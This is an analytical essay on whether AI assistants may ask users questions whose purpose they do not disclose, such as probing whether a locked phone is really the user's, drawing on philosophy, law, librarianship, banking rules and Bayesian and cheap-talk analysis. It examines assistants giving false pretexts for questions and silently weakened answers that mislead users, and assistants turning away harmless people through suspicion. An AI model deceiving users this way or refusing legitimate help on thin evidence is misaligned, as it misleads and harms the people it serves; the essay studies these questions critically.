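The test of whether a practice could be announced comes from Immanuel Kant. In 1795 he wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle behind an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) stresses that failing the test shows a principle is wrong, but passing it doesn't show the principle is right. Kant's examples are plans that would fail if announced. For instance, a large state can't announce that it means to absorb a smaller one that divides its territory, because the small states would unite against it.

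An undisclosed probe fails a strict test that requires a practice to still work after it is announced. If a developer announces that its assistant gives less help to people who say the phone is their partner's, stalkers will say it's their own. But a police raid on the mafia would fail the same test, since nobody would be there if the police announced the date, and this hardly makes the raid unjust. The police can still announce that they sometimes carry out raids without warning. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a US agency can publicly defend a general policy of giving the "Glomar response", in which it refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists, if there are procedural checks and open discussion of the legitimate grounds for secrecy.

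A developer can likewise announce that its assistant considers everything users write, including their replies to its questions, when deciding how much to help. A stalker would learn little from this about which reply to give. A question with an undisclosed purpose therefore passes the test when the practice is described in these general terms.

Pretext questions, which come with a false reason for asking, would damage trust more if disclosed, even in general terms. If a developer admitted that its assistant sometimes gives false reasons for its questions, users would have grounds to doubt the true reasons as well. The questions might still work, since police in much of the United States are allowed to lie to suspects, and suspects still confess. But an assistant mostly talks to people who have done nothing wrong, and it needs them to believe its reasons for routine questions, such as which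 version of iOS they have.

Even an announced practice may be unfair if the developer is powerful enough to ignore objections. Kant's examples have this weakness, because a strong enough despot could announce almost anything without spoiling his plans, and so could a company whose customers have nowhere else to go. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) describes a more demanding version, associated with John Rawls, in which moral rules must be suitable for people to know, teach and use to justify their behaviour to one another. A developer could probably justify a quiet check to the phone's owner by explaining that some people who send this request are stalking a partner, and that somebody might try it on her phone too. It would be harder to explain why the assistant had given her a false reason.

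Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that an action that would be wrong if done openly could be right if done secretly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. A developer who followed him might promise never to test users' intentions, train its assistant to test them anyway, and feel justified if this prevented enough stalking. But Sidgwick's argument depends on a reasonable prospect of secrecy, which is unlikely here because an assistant questions very large numbers of people, who can compare their conversations, and researchers can test it systematically.

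### Information given for one purpose

A user might object to what happens to the answer as well as to how the assistant obtained it. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. Each setting has norms about who may share what information, about whom, with whom, and on what terms. For example, a patient tells her doctor that she is pregnant so that the doctor can treat her. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor breaks those terms, even though the patient gave the information freely and it is true.

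Someone who writes "it's my husband's phone" is writing to what looks like a help desk. If the assistant uses the reply only to decide how detailed an answer to give, the breach is slight, and arguably there is none, because the information stays in the conversation. The breach is much clearer if the reply goes into a safety note that affects later conversations, or to a human reviewer who may refer the case to the police. A developer could therefore make undisclosed probes easier to defend by using the answers only within the conversation.

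Nissenbaum allows a new practice to override established norms if it serves the values of the setting better, so a developer could defend a question with an undisclosed purpose on safety grounds. Her theory also protects the stalker's target. A stalker who reads the messages that friends and relatives sent to the target's phone violates the terms on which they wrote, and that violation is far more serious than an assistant asking a question with a second, undisclosed purpose.

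### The case for asking quietly

People often judge one another without saying so. A shopkeeper who asks a teenager what the lighter fluid is for may be both making conversation and checking that the teenager won't misuse it. A doctor who asks how a child got a bruise may be thinking about both treatment and abuse. Most people expect shopkeepers and doctors to use their judgement, so few would call either dishonest.

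This argument is sound where the expectation exists. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that a statement is a lie only if the speaker vouches for its truth. Two hardened negotiators who both expect bluffing don't vouch for claims such as "That is the highest I can go", so on his view they aren't lying. If users similarly expected assistants to weigh their answers, an undisclosed probe would mislead few of them. But that expectation isn't yet general, and OpenAI's published ban on asking about intent gives ChatGPT users a reason to expect the opposite. Users also have only a friendly sentence to judge by, without the facial expression that a teenager can see on a shopkeeper.

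Defenders can also correctly say that withholding a reason isn't lying. Some philosophers add that keeping a person in the dark isn't even deception, since not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing that it is Riga. On that view, an assistant can honestly ask "Is it your own phone or a relative's?" without giving a reason. But a definition in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* treats deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. Adding "Then I can give you the right steps" encourages the user to conclude that this is the question's only purpose, so it is less honest than giving no reason. An assistant that won't disclose that it is also testing the user's intent would do better to leave out the explanation, although many users would assume it anyway.

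A general notice could correct the assumption without revealing which questions are probes. Kant's test requires only that a principle could be made public, so a notice that nobody reads might satisfy it while leaving users as mistaken as before. Nissenbaum has described a related problem with privacy policies, which leave out important details if they are short enough to read and go unread if they include them. Here a short notice would probably be enough, because the user mainly needs one fact: "Your answers may affect how much I can help." Beside the box where people type, it would work like a sign at a shop entrance that tells all customers about the cameras without accusing any of them. In a long policy document, the same sentence would reach few of the people the assistant questions. A notice also can't excuse a pretext question, because the reason given for that question would still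 be false.

The best argument for not disclosing a question's purpose is tact. It would be cruel to ask innocent users, some of them victims of stalking, whether they are stalkers. Many might prefer a gentle question to a full explanation of the assistant's suspicions. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought that someone who comforts a sick friend with a falsehood does not lie, because the friend would presumably consent. A developer could likewise presume that innocent phone owners consent to an undisclosed check, since it also protects their own phones.

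But tact is more often a reason to word a question gently than to hide its purpose. An assistant can ask, "Is the phone yours? If it belongs to someone else, there is less I can help with," which discloses the purpose without accusing anyone. Hiding the purpose is easier to justify when even a gentle disclosure might hurt the user, as it might if they seem suicidal. The purpose is then the user's own safety, so their consent is easier to presume.

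A tougher defence is that stalkers have no right to honesty. Grotius and the twentieth-century philosopher Alan Donagan built a similar idea into their definitions of lying, so that telling a would-be murderer something false about where his victim is hiding doesn't count as lying. Critics such as Sissela Bok find such definitions too narrow, because it seems possible to lie to a murderer even if one ought to. Either way, the defence applies only to the guilty. The assistant asks its question before it knows who is writing, so it gives the same misleading impression to the owner and the executor, who have done nothing to lose their right to honesty.

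### Answers that hide what they leave out

A developer could have the assistant stop asking about ownership and give everyone the same safe completion. This seems more honest because the assistant tests nobody, but whether it is depends on whether users can tell from the answer that something is missing.

Suppose the executor asks how to get into a dead relative's phone. To avoid helping a possible stalker, the assistant doesn't mention that specialist firms can sometimes recover data from locked phones, and explains only how to reset the device. Everything it says is true, but the executor assumes the answer is complete, resets the phone and erases the photographs he was trying to save.

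By Ellin's standard, the assistant deceived him if it meant him to think the answer was complete. His mistake is also worse than the one an undisclosed probe would have caused, because the omission misled him about what he could do with the phone rather than about the assistant's motives, and he can't undo the result. If the assistant had asked the probing question, he could at least have explained that he was an executor, and it might then have told him about the firms.

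An assistant can easily avoid this deception by adding "There are other methods that I won't go into here." The executor would know to look elsewhere before erasing anything, and a stalker would learn very little. Anthropic's rule that Claude must not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort supports this kind of disclosure.

An assistant may also combine the two practices by asking a question without disclosing that it tests the user's intent, distrusting the reply, and then shortening its answer without saying so. The user then doesn't know that the reply mattered or that anything is missing. If a developer is willing to disclose only the test or the omission, it should disclose the omission, because a user who knows that an answer is incomplete can still look for the rest.

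## What professions require of people who question for two purposes

Psychiatrists, police officers, librarians and bank staff all ask questions that can serve two purposes. Their professions have had decades to decide how much the person answering should know, and their rules differ widely, depending largely on what happens to the answer. Forensic psychiatrists must tell people they are being assessed, while a bank clerk in Britain can go to prison for revealing that the bank has reported a customer.

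### Psychiatrists who report to a court

A forensic psychiatrist examines people for a court or another outside party, not to treat them. The questions can sound just like a treating doctor's, and people are used to doctors who want to help them and keep their secrets. The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law's *Ethics Guidelines for the Practice of Forensic Psychiatry* (2005) therefore require a warning at the start. The psychiatrist should explain whom they are working for, that they are not the person's doctor, and that what the person says may not stay confidential. Forensic psychologists follow a similar rule.

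The U.S. Supreme Court's *Estelle v. Smith* (1981) shows what can happen without a warning. Texas charged Ernest Smith with murder after a grocery-store robbery in which his accomplice shot a clerk. The trial judge wanted to be sure Smith was competent to stand trial, meaning he understood the charges and could help his lawyer. A psychiatrist, James Grigson, interviewed Smith in jail for about 90 minutes and found him competent.

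After convicting Smith, the jury had to decide whether he would remain a danger to society, one of three questions that determined whether he would be executed. Grigson was the state's only witness at that hearing. Relying on the same 90-minute interview, he testified that Smith was a severe sociopath who would commit similar crimes again and whom no treatment could change. He gave particular weight to Smith's account of the robbery, because Smith described taking the dead man's gun and the money without expressing regret. But Smith had no reason to think he needed to show remorse in a test of his competence.

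All nine justices agreed that the death sentence could not stand. Six of them held that Texas had violated Smith's right not to incriminate himself, because nobody had warned him that he could stay silent or that his words could be used to argue for his execution. The examination had begun with a "limited, neutral purpose", but the state then used it against him. The Court also held that Texas had denied Smith his lawyers' help, since nobody had told them that the examination would cover his future dangerousness. The other three justices would have decided the case on that ground alone, and one of them, William Rehnquist, doubted that the right against self-incrimination applied at all.

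The U.S. Supreme Court described two ways Texas could have examined Smith properly. The psychiatrist could have warned him and obtained his consent to the wider use. If Smith had refused, the competency examination could still have gone ahead, as long as the state used the results only to assess his competence. A developer has the same two options. It can tell users that their answers affect how much help they will get, or it can ask whose phone it is and use the answer only to choose the right instructions.

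The second option requires the developer to also control later uses, such as the safety notes discussed earlier. The Court's objection didn't depend on whether Grigson had planned from the start to testify about dangerousness.

The comparison is limited because Smith was in custody, the state had ordered the interview, and his life depended on it, whereas a chatbot user can close the window. The Court relied on Smith's circumstances and declined to extend its ruling to every interview that might influence a sentence. The case therefore gives users no constitutional right to know why ChatGPT is asking them something. It does support the complaint made earlier on behalf of the man whose wife was in hospital, that people who misunderstand the purpose of a question leave out information that would help them.

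A warning will also lead some people to refuse to talk. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that an examination of this kind would be meaningless without the defendant's cooperation. The Court accepted that some defendants would refuse, and told the state to prove dangerousness in some other way in those cases.

People also don't always absorb a warning. The best-known research concerns the Miranda warning, which US police give to suspects before questioning them in custody. In *Everyone Knows Their Miranda Rights* (2010), Richard Rogers and colleagues found serious misunderstandings among both defendants and college students, including the belief that a suspect's silence could be used as evidence of guilt. Even someone who understood a warning at first may gradually come to treat a psychiatric examiner as their own doctor, and the psychiatrists' guidelines make the examiner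 responsible for watching for this. Friendly conversation with an assistant could have the same effect, so a few words attached to the question itself would probably work better than a notice at sign-up.

### Police who want accurate answers

The most ambitious international standard for interviewing rejects lying to suspects, which police in much of the United States are allowed to do. The standard, usually called the Méndez Principles, began with a 2016 report by Juan Méndez, then the United Nations' expert on torture. The full text is the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021), which a committee of 15 drafted with advice from more than 80 specialists in policing, intelligence, psychology and law. It covers interviews of witnesses, victims and suspects by police, soldiers, intelligence officers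 and anyone else acting in an official capacity.

Under the Principles, interviewers must be honest and may not deceive people with lies, misrepresentations, exaggerations or partial truths, and an official who lies may be abusing state power. Interviewers may look for common ground with the person they are questioning, but not under false pretences. The ban on partial truths covers more than the traditional definition of lying, and it would count against a question that secretly tests intent, even when the stated reason for asking is true.

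The Principles also recommend that interviewers explain early and explicitly why they want to talk to someone and how the interview will proceed. When the person is in custody, this is partly a legal duty, because the authorities must give the reasons for an arrest. The explanation is also meant to build trust by making the process predictable and showing that the interviewer is sincere. The Principles rule out "informal talks" that risk getting around the protections of an official interview. An officer who chats with a suspect in the car to see what they reveal is still questioning them.

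Interviewers can meet these requirements without revealing everything they know. They may plan when to disclose evidence, because a suspect who hears it too early can adjust their account to fit, and a witness may start to confuse it with their own memories. National law may limit how long they can hold it back. Under the Principles, then, the person should know the reason for the interview, but not necessarily the details the interviewer will check their answers against. The short general notice suggested earlier for assistants would make the same distinction.

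The Association for the Prevention of Torture bases these rules partly on research showing that coercion makes people less willing to cooperate and more likely to say whatever will end the pressure. Presenting suspects with false evidence increases false confessions, while rapport and open questions produce more accurate accounts. The US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG) did its own review of the research and found that non-coercive interviewing based on rapport is the most effective way to get accurate information. A United Nations manual for its police officers is based on the Principles.

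This evidence is less decisive for chatbots because it mainly compares patient, respectful questioning with threats, pressure and fabricated evidence. Chatbot questions that secretly test a user's intent are usually friendly and involve no threat, so experiments on coercion can't show that such questions produce worse answers. The ban on partial truths rests more on the ethics of official power than on findings about accuracy.

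The research on confirmation bias is easier to apply. Interviewers who already believe someone is guilty tend to ask leading questions and interpret the answers as confirmation. The Principles therefore tell them to look for innocent explanations as actively as for guilty ones. In the locked phone example, "What happened with the phone?" would let an executor explain that his aunt has died. "Is it your own phone or a relative's?" would let him say only that it is a relative's, and an assistant already watching for stalkers could count that answer against him.

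### Librarians and the man who asked about a bomb

Reference librarians' work is the most like an assistant's of all these professions. They answer strangers' questions on any subject, often can't tell who is asking, and don't see how people use the information after they leave.

In 1976 the library scholar Robert Hauptman tested how reference librarians would respond to a dangerous request. *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003) reports that he visited six public and seven academic libraries and tried to look like a person of questionable character. After checking that he was talking to the reference librarian, he asked for information on making a small explosive, including the chemical properties of cordite, and then asked whether the explosive could blow up a suburban house.

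The librarians mostly helped him, or tried to, and asked little about his reasons. Hauptman concluded that they had put their professional commitment to supplying information ahead of their responsibility to the community. Later writers extended the test to other subjects. *Making assumptions about patrons* (2009), a post on a library student's blog, quotes a textbook by Rubin on whether librarians should explain how to freebase cocaine. The student thought they should, because refusing would break the profession's promise of the highest level of service to everyone.

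Holt (2003) objected more broadly in *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts*, arguing that people have a right to inform themselves without explaining why. Writing as president of a library association after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Holt thought librarians who acted on Hauptman's advice would become informers against anyone whose reading seemed dangerous. The man asking about cordite might have been writing a thriller, and in fact he was doing research. Holt also told of a woman in Raleigh, North Carolina, whom police visited some days after she read a newspaper article headlined "Bomb School" on a shared computer in her apartment complex.

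Holt accepted that a librarian with concrete knowledge of an unlawful plot has to decide what to do about it, but a question about explosives and a shabby coat fall well short of such knowledge. OpenAI draws a similar distinction between a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb and one who says he wants to fill it.

Holt's point about the thriller writer is less conclusive. The librarians were lucky that Hauptman was harmless, since they had learned almost nothing that would distinguish him from a bomber. Thirteen visits by one man also can't show how librarians behaved in general, and because Hauptman never went back looking respectable, he couldn't tell whether his appearance made any difference. He tested the librarians without their knowledge, much as an undisclosed probe tests a user.

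The experiment still had a considerable effect on the profession, although librarians had not agreed on an answer to the bomb question fifteen years later. Introducing a journal issue on the subject, Hauptman (1991) recalled in *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* that library journals had published virtually nothing on ethics before the experiment, but a great many articles in the 1980s. In the same issue, Rosemary Ruhig Du Mont described a long dispute between librarians who saw themselves as neutral and those who felt responsible to society as a whole, including people who never used a library. She thought the second group had failed to produce a clear moral principle to support their view.

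### Asking about use without judging it

While librarians argued about whether to consider a reader's purpose, others were training them to ask about it for a purely practical reason: to find out what the reader really needed. In *Neutral questioning* (1986), Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney advise librarians to ask about the situation that led to the request, the gap in the reader's understanding, and the intended use of the information. One of their sample questions is "How are you planning to use this information?"

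An assistant screening for bomb-makers could ask in exactly the same words, but the librarian uses the reply to choose better material and still helps the reader if the answer is embarrassing or strange. "Neutral" originally meant free of the librarian's own assumptions, though. Dervin and Dewdney wanted librarians to stop building those assumptions into closed questions such as "Do you want a book or a journal?", which force readers to choose between options that may not matter to them.

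A reader's purpose can change the answer. *Neutral Questioning* (Lin, 2010), a review of the method, repeats an example in which a reader asks a librarian for material on earthquakes. The librarian asks how it would help, and the reader says it would show whether China has had an earthquake. When the librarian asks how knowing that would help, the reader explains that they have to write a report on a natural disaster in some country. A librarian who took the first request literally might have produced a book on seismology.

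Asking a library user "Why do you want this information?" often goes badly. Dewdney and Michell (1997), in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, attribute this to the question's ambiguity, which can provoke unhelpful or even hostile replies. A user who wants to know where the statistics journals are may hear it as a demand to justify being there. Many users don't realise that a librarian's questions are part of an interview, so they don't understand why the librarian is suddenly interested in their motives.

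The remedy is to give the reason before asking. Lin recommends an indirect form, in which the librarian explains that knowing the purpose might help them find more suitable material. Librarians who answer questions by chat sometimes have a script for this. In one example from Radford and Connaway's *Are We Getting Warmer?* (2007), the librarian asks whether the request is for a school assignment and for what grade, explaining that this is to avoid sending something too hard or too easy. The stated reason is true, and the patron can see at once how the answer will be used.

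Librarians also learn when to stop asking questions about sensitive subjects. Someone asking about drug misuse or AIDS might be a student, a patient or a worried friend. The librarian needs some idea of which in order to search well, but should not press for details if the reply is vague. Librarians can also describe what other people usually want. For example, a librarian could say that some people asking about HIV tests want to compare their reliability, while others want to know when to use each one or where to get tested, and then ask which would be most useful. The person can then choose without disclosing anything personal. An assistant asked about a locked phone could likewise list the usual situations, such as a forgotten passcode or a death in the family, but this would also give a stalker plausible cover stories.

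The evidence that neutral questioning works is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Dewdney's field experiment, as Lin describes it, 24 librarians at three large public libraries formed three groups of eight. One learned neutral questioning, another learned general interviewing skills, and the third had no training. Dewdney recorded 332 interviews and surveyed 236 readers. The neutral questioning group gave more helpful information than the others, but its members were no more helpful after the training than before, so they may have been better librarians from the start. The training seemed to make them more flexible, though, as well as more willing to ask open questions and less likely to jump to conclusions about what a reader wanted.

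Other studies suggest that librarians could have asked better questions. An analysis of 336 interviews at four public libraries found that 90% of the librarians' questions were closed. In another study, about 30% of what readers said concerned their purpose or intended use, but only 6% of what librarians asked did. Readers were evidently willing to explain their reasons when the conversation allowed it.

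Some librarians complained that the method took too long and felt like prying. Its supporters replied that readers keep control because they decide how much to say. That defense works in a library, where someone who declines to explain can usually still have the book, but it would be weak for an assistant that treats reluctance as a warning sign, because saying less would count against the user.

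The library scholar Patrick Wilson objected to the practice itself. Under his "face value" rule, librarians should answer the question as the reader asked it and treat every reader alike. Lin suspects that Wilson's real objection was to selective questioning. When a librarian questions only some readers closely, this may be professional skill or prejudice. Developers face the same problem. An assistant that asks about ownership only when a message sounds suspicious will burden honest people who write clumsily or mention a husband. Asking everyone who wants to bypass a passcode would be fairer, but it would delay many more honest people.

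### Asking directly about suicide

Suicide screening now uses direct questions, although doctors once worried that asking patients about suicide might put the idea into their heads. A nurse or doctor asks whether the patient has wished to be dead or thought about killing themselves, and follows a yes with questions about plans and past attempts. They ask directly because a vague question such as "You're not feeling too low, are you?" invites a reassuring reply, and the answer may be too unclear to act on.

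Research gives little support to the old worry that asking people about suicide will give them suicidal thoughts. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 papers covering adolescents and adults, some from the general population and some from higher-risk groups. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them, and some results suggested that asking might help.

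One of the strongest individual studies is *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), in which Gould and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 New York high-school students to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. The researchers also found no sign of harm among students already at risk. Such studies can't rule out that a question occasionally upsets someone badly, but they make it hard to defend a general policy of avoiding the subject.

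In OpenAI's rope example, the assistant doesn't ask whether the user is thinking about suicide. Given these findings, fear of planting the idea would be a weak reason not to ask. OpenAI may have better ones, since an assistant that gets a worrying answer can't stay with the person or call a colleague, as a nurse can.

The research on asking patients about suicide undermines the assumption that a sensitive question has to be disguised to protect the person answering it, but it doesn't show that people would take a direct question about harming others equally well. A patient asked about suicide hears concern for their own safety, and an honest "yes" normally brings help. If a phone owner is asked whether she is stalking someone, she hears an accusation, and admitting it would get her less help. Even in medicine, some patients hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being kept in hospital against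 their will.

### Banks that must keep a suspicion secret

Banking has the clearest rule in favour of concealment. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, recommends that countries require banks to report suspicious transactions and forbid them to tell the customer about the report. Revealing a report is known as tipping off. Under the United Kingdom's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee who tips off a customer can face up to two years in prison if the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. The rule exists because a launderer who learns of the report can move the money or destroy the records before investigators arrive.

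Staff may still make reasonable, tactful enquiries about an unusual transaction, which guidance from the UK's Joint Money Laundering Steering Group treats as normal good practice, not as tipping off. A clerk can ask a customer about the source of a large deposit and privately doubt the answer. The clerk may even know that the bank has already reported the account. In that case the question is an undisclosed probe, and the law forbids the clerk to tell the customer about the report.

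The Financial Action Task Force recognises that even a tactful question can reveal a bank's suspicion to the customer. If a bank reasonably believes that its usual checks would alert the customer, it may skip them and report its suspicion instead, without telling the customer. It then leaves the questions to investigators.

Several features make this secrecy easier to defend than a developer's. Legislatures imposed it openly, so anyone can read the rule and campaign to change it. Banks also tell customers in general terms that they check for financial crime, so a customer asked about a deposit has a fair idea why. The bank hides only the particular report, which goes to an outside body, in Britain the National Crime Agency, that can compare it with other information and has its own legal powers and duties. Regulators inspect how banks handle the process and can fine those that do it badly.

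Even with these safeguards, innocent customers can suffer. A bank may delay a payment or close an account and not be allowed to explain why, so the customer can't correct a misunderstanding. The benefit of the secrecy is also hard to measure, because that would require knowing which launderers would have fled if warned.

Almost none of the reasons for the banks' rule apply to an ordinary chatbot. No comparable law requires it to hide why it asks whose phone a user has, and no regulator routinely examines whether it questions people fairly. In most cases it doesn't report its suspicion to anyone who could investigate, but gives a shorter answer or refuses. Telling the user that ownership affects how much it can help would then not harm any investigation. A stalker might change his story in response, which is a reason to avoid giving him useful clues, but it doesn't create a duty of secrecy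 to the police.

The closest parallel is OpenAI's practice of referring some cases to law enforcement after human review. If a reviewer has just told the police about an imminent attack, warning the user could put lives at risk, so temporary silence about the referral seems as reasonable as a bank's silence about a report. But that wouldn't justify hiding the purpose of routine questions from everyone else, just as a bank's duty to keep a report secret doesn't require it to pretend that it never checks for money laundering.

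## How much an unverified answer can tell, and how much the question gives away

When someone says that a locked phone is their own, the assistant usually can't check. The reply may still be useful, because some people who mean harm will answer badly. How useful it is depends on how often people who mean harm and people who don't give the same answer. An example with invented numbers shows how easily the reply can become useless.

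Suppose 1,000 people ask how to get into a locked phone, and 20 of them mean harm. The assistant asks each one whether the phone is theirs and helps only those who give an acceptable answer. Of the 980 harmless people, 931 (95%) give one. The other 49 are honest, but they make a joke, object to the question, or write "my wife's" without mentioning that she is in hospital. Of the 20 who mean harm, 12 (60%) lie successfully.

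The assistant now helps 943 people, 12 of whom mean harm. Suppose the right answer then becomes widely known, so 19 of the 20 people who mean harm (95%) give it.

| Invented example | Harmful people stopped | Harmless people turned away | Harmful share of those helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Question, answer not widely known | 8 | 49 | 1.3% |
| Question, answer widely known | 1 | 49 | 2.0% |

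Once the answer is known, the harmful share is back where it started, but the assistant still turns away 49 harmless people.

The general condition comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of harm after the answer = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a harmful person gives this answer divided by the chance that a harmless person gives it. Before the question, the odds of harm are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An acceptable answer has a ratio of 0.60/0.95, about 0.63, which lowers the odds to roughly 1 to 78. An unacceptable answer has a ratio of 0.40/0.05, or 8, which raises them to 8 to 49, but about six out of seven people who give one are still harmless. If harmful and harmless people give acceptable answers at the same rate, both ratios equal 1 and the answer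 doesn't change the odds.

Asking is justified only if the answer changes what the assistant should do, and a ratio other than 1 doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that helping one harmful person is as bad as turning away some number of harmless ones. If that number is below about 6, the assistant should help even those who fail, since refusing them would turn away 49 harmless people to stop 8 harmful ones. If it is above about 78, the assistant should refuse even those who pass. The question is useful only between those limits, and counting the time it takes to ask would narrow that range. Once the answer is widely known, both limits become 49, and the assistant would do as well by treating everyone alike.

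The base rate matters just as much. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council imagined 10,000 security employees, 20 of them serious violators, taking a lie-detector test more accurate than those in use. Set to catch 16 of the 20, the test would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees, or 100 for each violator caught. The Council calculated that the base rate affects this ratio far more than the test's accuracy or the strictness of the threshold. Likewise, in the phone example, if 200 of the 1,000 people meant harm instead of 20, the original question would stop 80 of them and turn away only 40 harmless people.

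A check that catches hardly anyone might still deter some people. The National Research Council allows that even a lenient lie-detector test might deter spies, especially if they don't know how lenient it is. A question about ownership might likewise discourage someone who was only half-inclined to spy on a partner. But the deterrent is probably much weaker, because a spy who fails a test risks a career, while someone who gives a chatbot the wrong answer usually loses only a few seconds.

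### Claims that cost nothing

The invented 95% success rate is not especially pessimistic. Economists call messages that are free to send "cheap talk". In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when the sender knows something the listener doesn't, how much such messages can convey depends on how far the two want the same thing.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with a company that is hiring a woman called Sally for either a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be overwhelmed by the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and the company can't easily monitor her work, she wants that job whatever her ability. She will then claim to be able either way, so the company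 learns nothing from her answer.

This also hurts Sally when her ability is high. In Farrell and Rabin's example, the company initially thinks high and low ability are equally likely, and it loses more by putting a low-ability person in the demanding job than by putting a high-ability person in the easy one. It therefore gives Sally the easy job whatever she says. An honest phone owner is in the same position if an assistant can't tell her from a stalker and chooses the cautious response.

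The US Open question resembles the version in which Sally has no reason to lie, and the phone question resembles the one in which she does, if owners get fuller help than anyone else. But "Is it your own phone or a relative's?" still separates owners from executors, because they need different instructions and neither gains by pretending to be the other. It can therefore remain a good clarifying question after it has become useless for testing intent.

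Cheap talk can also convey some information when interests only partly coincide. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender's information lies somewhere on a scale, and the sender reports only which broad band it falls in. Suppose Sally would like the company to think her slightly better than she is, but not so good that it gives her work she can't do. If she could name an exact level, she would exaggerate, and the company would discount what she said. If she can only choose between "beginner" and "experienced", the false answer may overstate her ability by more than she wants. Similarly, someone asking an assistant about network security might describe their experience fairly honestly, because instructions written for an expert are useless to a beginner. This could help the assistant pitch its answer, but a skilled attacker would have no reason to deny being skilled.

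A developer can also remove the reason to lie by giving everyone the same safe completion, such as the reset procedure, but then the assistant doesn't need to ask.

The theory assumes that people lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people seem to lie less, and to question one another's statements less, than game theory suggests. That is one reason a simple question might catch a few people at first, like the 8 in the invented example. But these may be the careless and half-hearted ones, and someone who has planned the harm in advance is more likely to have planned a reply too.

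### Questions that are hard to lie to

It is easy to lie when asked a single question about ownership. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) examines whether a set of questions could work better when the examiner can't verify any of the answers. In the model, the examiner decides which combinations of yes and no answers to accept. Honest people answer truthfully. A cheat doesn't know the accepted combinations but has noticed some patterns in them, and guesses among the combinations that fit those patterns.

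For example, suppose an examiner wants to find scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If the examiner asks about each field directly, a cheat may notice that every accepted scholar who said no to one field said yes to the other two. The cheat can then pass every time by answering the same way.

The examiner could instead ask about three books, each known only to scholars interested in a particular pair of the fields. A scholar with two of the interests knows exactly one book, and a scholar with all three knows every book, so the accepted combinations of answers contain either one yes or three. No single answer now determines another. The same cheat has to guess among eight combinations, four of which the examiner accepts, and so passes half the time. Glazer and Rubinstein also construct a set of seven questions for a problem with four acceptable kinds of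 person, which reduces the cheat's chance to one in three. With a great many acceptable kinds, a well-designed set can reduce it almost to zero.

The design of the questions matters more than their number. In one example, adding a fourth question raises a cheat's chance of passing from three in four to four in five. A cheat who can spot more complicated patterns also does better, and one who knows all the accepted combinations always passes.

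The model is ingenious but fits the phone example badly. It assumes that cheats study patterns of answers without imagining what an acceptable person would say. Glazer and Rubinstein concede that someone who could infer from the answers what kind of person the examiner wants would probably pass, and it is easy to imagine owning a phone. The approach suits cases in which a truthful person has detailed knowledge that an outsider would struggle to invent, such as the working habits of a specialist profession.

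In the model, honest people also never make mistakes, but real people forget things and misread questions. If harmless people had an independent 5% chance of failing each of seven questions, about 30% would fail at least one. In the invented example, that would mean turning away almost 300 people instead of 49.

Glazer and Rubinstein consider it an advantage that asking about books hides the examiner's interest in the fields. An assistant using this method would be using undisclosed probes by design. If it also invented a reason for asking about the books, its probes would become pretext questions.

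Research on integrity tests, which employers use to judge whether applicants are likely to be honest at work, gives some support to the idea that direct questions are the easiest to prepare for. *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* reports a study in which participants took one test with an obvious purpose and another that disguised it. Some participants simply took the tests, some tried to look good, and others were coached in simple rules for answering. The study found strong evidence that people could be coached for the obvious test.

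### Second tries and help from other people's answers

The cheats in Glazer and Rubinstein's model get one attempt, but a chatbot user can often start a new conversation and try again. Someone with a one-in-three chance of passing each time has about a 70% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. In practice the tries aren't independent, because people learn from failure.

In *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, job applicants who had failed a personality test tried a different approach when they retook it, while those who had passed mostly repeated their earlier answers. On several scales, people with low first scores improved by more than a standard deviation, a large change for a trait that is supposed to be stable. *Retesting personality in employee selection* (2013) reports that applicants were more likely to fake their second set of answers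 if they had learned that a low personality test score was why they didn't get the job. An assistant that explains exactly why it found an answer unacceptable gives its users similar feedback.

People also learn from one another. Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski (2011), in *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking*, found that faking on an organisation's personality test increased as a rumour spread about how to answer it. After a year, the organisation added a warning that appeared during the test if someone's first page of answers looked faked. According to NeoAcademic's *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests with Interactive Warnings* (2012), fewer people were still giving such answers by the end of the test. The organisation could recognise this kind of faking from the answers, but an assistant wouldn't know whom to warn, because "It's mine" looks the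 same whether or not it is true.

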